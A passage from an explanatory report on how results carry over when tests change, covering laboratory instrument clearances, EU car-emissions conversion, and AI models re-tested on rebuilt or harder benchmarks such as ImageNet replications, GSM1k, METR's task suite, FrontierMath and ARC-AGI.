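5. If the results meet all the criteria and the test's intended use hasn't changed, the company files the evidence in its own records and starts selling the test for the new instrument. If not, it fixes the problem or applies to FDA for a new clearance.

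The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a company that sees a 4% difference first can easily persuade itself that 5% was always acceptable.

The criteria also have to suit the decision doctors make with the result. Suppose doctors treat patients whose reading is 100 or more, and the new instrument reads 3% higher than the old one. A patient at 98 on the old instrument gets about 101 on the new one and receives treatment. A company that compared only very healthy and very ill patients might report excellent agreement and miss this, because none of its samples would be near 100.

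Small differences can also add up if a company compares each new instrument only with the one before it. Four changes of 2.5% in the same direction produce a total difference of about 10%. The carry-over has no fixed end date, so the danger grows with the number of changes. Comparing every new instrument with the one in the original clearance prevents this.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the policy has worked, because companies keep the evidence in their own files. FDA can inspect those files, but the public doesn't see how often an instrument failed the criteria. As a second check, US rules require laboratories to verify a cleared test's performance on their own equipment before they report patients' results.

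AI developers face a similar choice when deciding whether to reuse a safety evaluation for a slightly modified model, though they have no direct equivalent of a split blood sample.

### Calculated translation: car emissions

Car makers in the EU must keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars they sell below a target. For many years the official figures came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which was gentler than real driving. In 2017 the EU began replacing it with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and accounts better for a car's optional equipment. The same car usually has higher official emissions under WLTP.

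The EU's CO2 targets up to 2020 were still on the NEDC scale. Testing every car under both procedures would have been expensive, and applying the old targets to WLTP results would have made the targets much stricter. The EU therefore had carmakers test cars under WLTP and convert the results to NEDC values with CO2MPAS, simulation software developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

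In outline, the maker tested a car under WLTP and entered the results into the software, along with details such as the car's weight, engine and gearbox. The software adjusted its model of the car until it reproduced the WLTP measurements, then simulated the car on the old cycle and calculated its emissions. The maker declared an NEDC value, and the authorities accepted it if it was not too far below the simulated one. Otherwise the maker had to run a physical NEDC test on the car. The authorities also required physical tests of some randomly chosen cars.

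This approach is more ambitious than a concordance table, which would convert every car with the same WLTP result to the same NEDC value, even though a heavy hybrid and a small petrol car can respond quite differently to a faster driving cycle. The software uses what engineers know about each car, and researchers could check its results against cars that had been through both tests. For Dora, the equivalent would be a model that calculated her score on the other test from its questions and the topics she was good at.

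#### A reason to declare high values

The conversion was temporary. From 2021 the EU set makers' targets on the WLTP scale, and it planned to derive them from the relationship between each maker's WLTP and NEDC values in 2020. In simplified form:

new target = NEDC target × (average WLTP value / average NEDC value)

In an invented example, a maker's cars average 100 grams per kilometre under NEDC and 120 under WLTP, and its NEDC target is 95. Its new target is 95 × 1.2, or 114. If the maker declares 126 instead of 120 under WLTP, its target rises to 119.7, a gain of 5.7 grams with no change to the cars. In later years it can declare the true value of 120 and be almost on target.

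Makers normally want low official emissions, because high ones can put off buyers and raise taxes. The rules therefore guarded against values that were too low and let makers declare more than they had measured. During the changeover, however, the risk was values that were too high, which the rules did not guard against. In 2018 the Commission reported that makers had a reason to inflate their WLTP values and that declared values were higher than measured ones. It also found signs that some test settings had raised the measured values, for example when a car started the test with a low battery and burned extra fuel to charge it.

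The EU responded by requiring makers to report their measured values and by basing the new targets on those instead of the declared values. A maker no longer gains by declaring 126 grams after measuring 120. The change does not help if the maker has prepared the car so that it actually emits 126 grams in the test, which only independent testing or a close look at the test conditions would reveal.

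Even with perfectly accurate software, the new targets could have been too lenient, because carmakers supplied the values used in the calculation. The military's faulty conversion table also let through results that should have failed, but there the error was in the table. Carmakers were affected by the link between the old and new tests, could influence the data behind it, and knew in advance how the EU would use that data.

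The four justifications depend on different conditions:

| Justification | What carries over | Time limit | Condition on which it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping content (CPA exam) | a pass in a retired section | the credit's expiry date, which many boards extended to June 2025 | each combination of old and new sections covers what the licence requires |
| Fairness to a year group (English school exams) | the share of pupils who get each grade | none | pupils with the same earlier results are still about equally able when they take the exam |
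| Shown equivalence (laboratory tests) | clearance to sell a test | none, until a further change | the comparison includes samples near the values at which doctors change their decisions |
| Calculated translation (car emissions) | a target set on the old scale | conversion to NEDC values until 2020 | the model is accurate, and makers can't gain by distorting the data that go into it |

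## AI models re-tested on rebuilt versions of the same benchmark

Re-testing AI models can avoid much of what weakened the bar exam studies. Researchers can run the same model on the old benchmark and the new one on the same day, so forgetting and poorly motivated volunteers don't affect the scores. In some experiments, they have also written the new benchmark to match the old one in content and difficulty. If a model then scores lower on the new one, there are three likely reasons: its developers adapted it too closely to the old questions (*overfitting*), some of those questions were in its training data, or the two tests differ in a way their builders did not notice.

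### New photographs for old image benchmarks

The classic experiments concern two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as ships and frogs, on CIFAR-10, and photographs into a thousand classes on ImageNet. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so part of the apparent progress might have been overfitting to those images.

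Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that models' accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They extended the work to ImageNet and more models in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For both test sets, they drew new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. Two of the researchers labelled the new CIFAR-10 images, a job students had done for the original. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, enough to measure each model's accuracy to within about a point.

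Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the models:

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
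| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The ranking hardly changed, and the changes at the top of the ImageNet list are within the margin of error. But if a buyer had set a pass mark of 75% on ImageNet, at least 30 models would have passed on the old images and none on the new ones. The same thing happened to the five electricians in the first table of this report.

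The old score also predicted the size of the drop. In percentages, the best-fitting lines are

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A model that scores 90% on the old CIFAR-10 images scores about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scores 95% on the old images scores about 88%, so a 5-point lead grows to more than 8 points. If developers had been fitting later models more closely to the old images, the lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore think overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop, though they can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

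The figures suggest that, on each benchmark, the new images were harder by about the same amount for every model. Recht and colleagues instead read the slopes as a sign that more accurate models are more robust. They also suggest a simple model of image difficulty and classifier skill, similar to the Rasch model. It predicts that old and new scores will fall on a straight line once the percentages are converted into positions on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, all seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table fell by between 0.42 and 0.47, whether they started at 98% or at 86%. The best of them lost fewer percentage points because they were close to 100%. The eight ImageNet models fell by between 0.32 and 0.36.

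### Why the new photographs were harder

To choose photographs for the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues showed each candidate to at least ten crowd workers, who ticked the ones that belonged to a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who tick a photograph is its *selection frequency*. Photographs with a low selection frequency tend to be harder for models to classify, so they matched the new test set to the old one on this measure. The average was 73% for the new set and 71% for the old.

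They also built two easier sets from the same pool. On photographs that at least 70% of workers had ticked, models scored 3.2 points lower than on the old test set, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched set. On the ten most-ticked photographs in each class, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, so the 14-point difference in average score came from how often workers had to tick a photograph for it to be included. The best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested differed by about as much.

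Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matched set wasn't really matched. When only ten people judge a photograph, luck has a large effect on its score. ImageNet's makers had already removed the unclear photographs, but the new pool from the photo-sharing site Flickr still contained many. If eight out of ten judges approve a photograph from each source, the one from Flickr is more likely to owe its score to luck.

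Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and the other contains ordinary coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those that land heads each time. About one ordinary coin in a thousand passes this test, and only more flips can distinguish it from a trick coin.

So they collected more judgements, from 40 workers per photograph. The old photographs now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Adjusting for this difference cut the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgements contain some noise, and after correcting for that too, they estimated the drop at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. They also repeated the original matching with five judgements per photograph instead of ten, and the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

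About 8 of the 12 points therefore came from how the new test was built. The rest may come from overfitting or from some other difference between the photographs, and the study can't separate the two. An evaluator who blamed the whole drop on overfitting would have marked down the old results far too much.

An exam board could make the same mistake if it tried out a large pool of mostly difficult questions on 20 candidates each and kept those that looked as easy as last year's. Some would have looked easy by luck, so the new exam would be harder than the board intended.

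### New school maths problems for language models

Contamination is a more obvious worry with language models. OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, in 2021. After it had been online for about three years, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a newly written equivalent.

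Paid writers produced 2,108 problems without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After a further quality check and some pruning so that the answers matched GSM8K's in size, 1,205 problems remained.

The researchers took more care than most test builders to check that the new problems were as hard as the old ones from GSM8K. They showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, people solved an average of 4.1 old ones or 4.4 new ones, which suggests that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both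 sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old are poor at arithmetic.

The largest drop on the new problems was 8 percentage points. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern to a lesser extent in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The scores of some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also fell substantially. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better.

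Subtracting 8 points from any of these GSM8K scores would have given a cautious estimate of the model's score on the new problems, but it would have underestimated the strongest models. Even when a model's score clearly dropped, its original score mostly reflected real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

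Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops among leading models. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one model.

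A model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from memorizing the old ones. When scores are this high, a small drop on the rebuilt test therefore doesn't show that the model's training data was clean, and the same contamination might raise its score much more on a harder test.

#### How much was memorised text

If a model has seen a passage many times, it assigns a high probability to the next word of that passage. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for memorised problems. For each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test problems, then compared it with the model's drop on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36. (The abstract labels this figure r², which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but another rank measure in the paper, Kendall's τ, is only 0.29 and fits the lower figure better.)

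The link between the probability a model assigns to the GSM8K text and its drop in score is weak, and several models don't fit it. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest and highest probabilities but had similar drops. The maths model Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the correct steps leaked that way. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

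Developers can also raise a score without training on the test questions, for example by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best on the benchmark. Testing the model on new questions can reveal this, even though a search of the training data can't.

Zhang and colleagues tested models between April and July 2024, so their results apply to models from that period. They kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. Once the problems are public, developers can train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, as they could with the old test.

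### METR's revised task suite

Some of the evidence on more recent models comes from evaluators who revised their own benchmarks and ran the same models again. These revisions usually change several things at once, so their results are harder to interpret than GSM1k's, but they are closer to what happens when an authority replaces a test.

METR, an American research organisation, measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 60-minute horizon has about an even chance of completing a programming job that takes an expert an hour.

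In January 2026 METR (2026) moved from its first task suite to a second, Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and edited 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 102 are unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest.

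METR re-estimated 14 models, and its announcement lists old and new horizons for seven of them.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

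The models again rank in the same order on both tests. The November version of GPT-4 had the largest proportional change, as its old horizon was 2.4 times its new one. GPT-5 had the largest absolute change. Its new horizon is about 1.6 times its old one, an increase of more than an hour and a quarter.

Changes of this size matter for a rule with a fixed limit. If a safety rule required extra precautions for any model with a horizon of at least two hours, o3 would be exempt at 94 minutes but covered at 121, even though the model had not changed.

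METR points out that the new estimates are generally within the old margins of error. The exception in the table is the November version of GPT-4, whose 3.6 minutes is just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1. But the margins are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and is 170 to 729 on the new one. The margins also reflect how much an estimate might change with an entirely different set of tasks. Because most of the old tasks are still in the new suite, the two estimates should be closer together than the margins suggest, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

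#### Separating the software from the tasks

METR also replaced its *harness*, the software through which a model receives instructions and uses tools. To see how much this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old harness, Vivaria, and the new one, Inspect.

| Model | Old tasks, old harness (minutes) | Old tasks, new harness (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
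| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Across the individual tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old harness. The other three differences, including the 42-minute rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, could be due to chance. On the new tasks, the choice of harness made almost no difference for the three models METR checked.

The new harness alone lowered o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raised it to about 120. Changing both at once would have shown only a 29% rise, hiding the opposite effects of the harness and the tasks. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

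#### A steeper trend

The revision also made progress look faster, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, which is equivalent to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for selecting them. The old results therefore predicted the ranking on the new suite better than they predicted the rate of progress.

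Estimates can also change when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 20% change would be larger than the combined effect of the new tasks and harness. METR notes that results depend more on modelling choices such as regularisation when the suite is closer to saturation. It had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report (METR, 2026).

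### Correcting the questions in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Tier 4, the hardest part, is research-level mathematics. Almost all the problems are unpublished, which protects them from contamination but means few outsiders can spot mistakes.

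In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch released the corrected version in June, the figure was 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the details:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
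| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

The last column is simple arithmetic on the other three.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the models' order is similar on the corrected version and their scores are "higher across the board". Correcting faulty problems can raise every score without changing the order. Suppose 38% of the problems have a fault that causes a right answer to be marked wrong. Two models that can solve 88% and 75% of sound problems would then score about 55% and 47% on the faulty version. Correcting the problems would raise their scores to 88% and 75%, widening the gap from 8 points to 13.

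The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%. Tier 4 has so few problems that this gap amounts to five or six of them.

The Decoder also reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, months before the correction. If that score comes from the faulty version, the jump to 88% reflects both better models and a better test, but the change in the test can't explain most of it. A score below 10% on the original 50 problems means at most four right answers. Even if Opus 4.5 had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected and received no credit for them, its corrected score would still be under 40%.

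Because scores rose on the corrected version, a model that passed the faulty version would probably have passed the corrected one too. A fail was a less reliable guide, since errors in the test might have kept the model below the pass mark. On GSM8K, by contrast, low scores were fairly trustworthy and high scores were open to doubt.

Re-testing models on a corrected benchmark can't reveal overfitting the way GSM1k did, because most of the problems are the same. This matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of it. Only new problems that no developer has seen could show whether this access has raised any model's score.

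### An index with new components

Some widely quoted AI scores are averages of many benchmarks, and they change whenever the publisher replaces one. One example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, from August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 51 on version 4.3, from a month later. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 50 on version 4.3.

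Neither model had become worse. Between those versions, the company had dropped a saturated science test, GPQA Diamond, and added harder ones. One of the new tests, GDP.pdf, counts for 10% of the index, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 33% on it. A model that scored 93% on an old test of equal weight and 33% on its replacement would lose 6 points on the index.

The order of the top models also depended on the version of the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 in early September, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which led OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points. Version 4.3 changed two components that together make up 15% of the index. In that version, Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, and Astra led Sol by 6 points.

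Changing how answers are graded can also affect scores. Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index mainly updated the AI models that grade the answers, along with one of the tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly as much as the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5. The index has since moved to version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations, so a score means little without the version number.

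## AI models tested on harder successor benchmarks

The rebuilt benchmarks in the previous section were meant to be about as hard as the originals, but most new AI benchmarks are deliberately harder because the best models already score near the maximum on the old ones. An old score might predict a model's score on the new test, its rank among other models, or how soon any model will do well on the new test. The evidence differs a lot across these three predictions.

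### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of their 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, meaning an index of at least 0.7. They then looked for properties that might slow saturation.

Most of the commonly suspected factors made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with hidden questions did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 had hidden questions, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

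Older benchmarks seem somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

The study also found less saturation in larger benchmarks, partly because the index uses a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. The index in the earlier example would fall from 0.93 to 0.46 if the test had 100,000 questions instead of 1,000 and the scores stayed the same. A larger test separates close scores better, but models won't necessarily take longer to master it.

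Deveci and Ataman (2025) found in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* that at least one OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model had scored 80% or more on 27 of 52 benchmarks. All but two of the other 25 benchmarks dated from 2024 or 2025. A model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others that tested the same type of reasoning, but models frequently scored lower on a harder new benchmark of that type.

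They also noticed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. By the time a successor has many results, few of the models tested on it have a published score on the old test, so it is hard to study old and new scores together.

### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

The ARC-AGI series is an exception because the foundation that runs it, the ARC Prize Foundation, still tests some new models on the old versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three versions.

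ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to reflect every shape across a red line. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, and people take about 30 seconds on each.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules have more steps and some depend on context. People take about five minutes per task.

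ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting, then achieve the goal. For each level, the scorers divide a human benchmark number of actions by the model's number and square the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finishes only the first three levels, at half the human's efficiency, scores 10%.

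Ten people tried each game in ARC-AGI-3, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. On this basis, the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark, though this doesn't mean that each person can solve every game. The earlier versions used a similar standard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average person gets about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

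### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The table lists nine systems with scores on both puzzle tests. Most of the figures come from Vahdati and colleagues. The scores for Claude Opus 5 are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and are for the "high" reasoning setting. Land's system combines several models. MindsAI and ARChitects are teams that entered the ARC Prize competitions, which limited them to a small computing budget.

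| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Old rank | New rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77.1% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Land | 94.5% | 72.9% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 80% | 37.6% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
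| MindsAI | 55.5% | 12.6% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| ARChitects | 53.5% | 16.5% | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's formula for the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 48/720, or 0.93, for all nine systems. For the top five on the old test, the sum is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. A drop like this is what one would expect from range restriction, since the five are much closer together on the old test than the nine are.

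But the lower figure depends entirely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its ARC-AGI-2 score comes from AI Stats, a third-party site that also lists an implausible 80% for o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The other four systems in the top five rank in the same order on both tests. Overall, the old scores predicted the new ranking well, but nine systems are too few to tell how well the old scores predicted the order at the top.

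The level of a system's score on the new test is harder to predict. Six of the nine systems reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the mark for the grand prize in the ARC Prize competitions, but only Opus 5 reached it on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues report that scores fall by a factor of two to three between the two tests, whatever the method, but in their own figures the factor is 1.1 for Deep Think and 4.4 for MindsAI.

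The drops look more alike on the bell-curve scale used for the photograph tests, where the nine systems fell by between 0.7 and 1.3. Subtracting the average drop from each system's old position on that scale predicts its new score to within about 9 percentage points. This forecast is useful, but much rougher than the one for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where the drops were nearly identical. It would probably be less accurate for a tenth system, because the average comes from the same nine results it predicts.

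### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 broke this pattern. Four models have scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, the latter with ARC Prize's standard software.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 98% | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 88.3% | 30.2% |
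| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | – | 62.7% |

Astra's ARC-AGI-1 score is the company's own figure, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored half a point higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-1, which would be a single task on a 200-task test. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored about 75 times as high as Gemini. The rank correlation between the four models' scores on the two tests is 0.4, but with so few models that is practically no evidence either way. Release order would have predicted the ARC-AGI-3 ranking better than the ARC-AGI-1 scores did.

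Scores near zero on a new test can be as uninformative as scores near the maximum on an old one, and the two lowest scores here, Gemini's and Opus 4.6's, are so close that they hardly rank the models. ARC Prize tested the models on 55 private games. If each game has five levels, a model that finishes only the easy first level as efficiently as the human benchmark earns a fifteenth of that game's points. On that assumption, Gemini's 0.40% is equivalent to finishing about three first levels across the 55 games, and Opus 4.6's lead over it is equivalent to less than one.

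There are several possible reasons why the old scores predicted so little about Opus 5 and Astra.

One possible explanation is that both models scored near the ceiling of ARC-AGI-1, where a large difference in ability can produce only a tiny difference in scores. Opus 5 may already have been far more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 11-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 fits this explanation, but even that lead was little indication of how large the gap would be on ARC-AGI-3.

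The games in ARC-AGI-3 also require players to find the evidence and work out the goal, whereas the puzzles show the test taker all the evidence at once. A model could be excellent at inferring rules from examples but unable to find the examples itself.

Practice on similar puzzles may also have raised the old scores. A developer can have a model invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think that identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use the same colours for those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

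This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it concerns only one model and doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. Under the three-part model of a score, practice on grid puzzles would carry over from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, which have the same format, but much less to a game. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the explanation that the games need different skills.

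The models' release dates also complicate the comparison, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 came out before ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 5 came out four months after it and Astra nearly six. The developers of the two later models could therefore have prepared for the new format. The foundation tried to limit the benefit of such preparation by publishing only 25 games, keeping 110 private, and making the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. It also says its official results should leave out systems specially prepared for the test, but outsiders can't see what developers put in their training data.

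The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan. Opus 5 wrote the games' rules as algebra, including equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Astra went further and invented its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. These notes look more like problem-solving than memory of particular games, though training on many similar games could also teach a model to write such notes.

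A fairer comparison would use models from before March 2026 that scored similarly on ARC-AGI-1 but differently on ARC-AGI-3. That isn't possible with the four models ARC Prize tested at launch, because none scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How much the harness matters

Astra's 62.7% is only one of its scores on ARC-AGI-3. With a different harness, it scored 99.9%.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

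| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

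OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning and condense its records. Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

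Both sides have a point. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a customer can get from a model running with all its usual features. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but a score from one can't be fairly compared with a score from the other. TNW found that many reports, including one of its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

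A harness can also be too closely adapted to a test. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, which shows that the model could read the screen and use the controls, so its failures weren't due to the format alone. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness, which shows that a good score with a specialised harness can be a poor predictor of performance on a slightly different task.

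The choice of harness adds a source of error when predicting ARC-AGI-3 scores from ARC-AGI-1 scores. It barely mattered on ARC-AGI-1, where a model solves each grid puzzle in one go and doesn't need to remember anything between moves. Forecasters have to specify which harness they assume for ARC-AGI-3, because Astra's two best scores are 37 points apart, a gap larger than Opus 5's entire score.

### How long each test lasted

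The old tests have been especially bad at predicting when models would master their successors.

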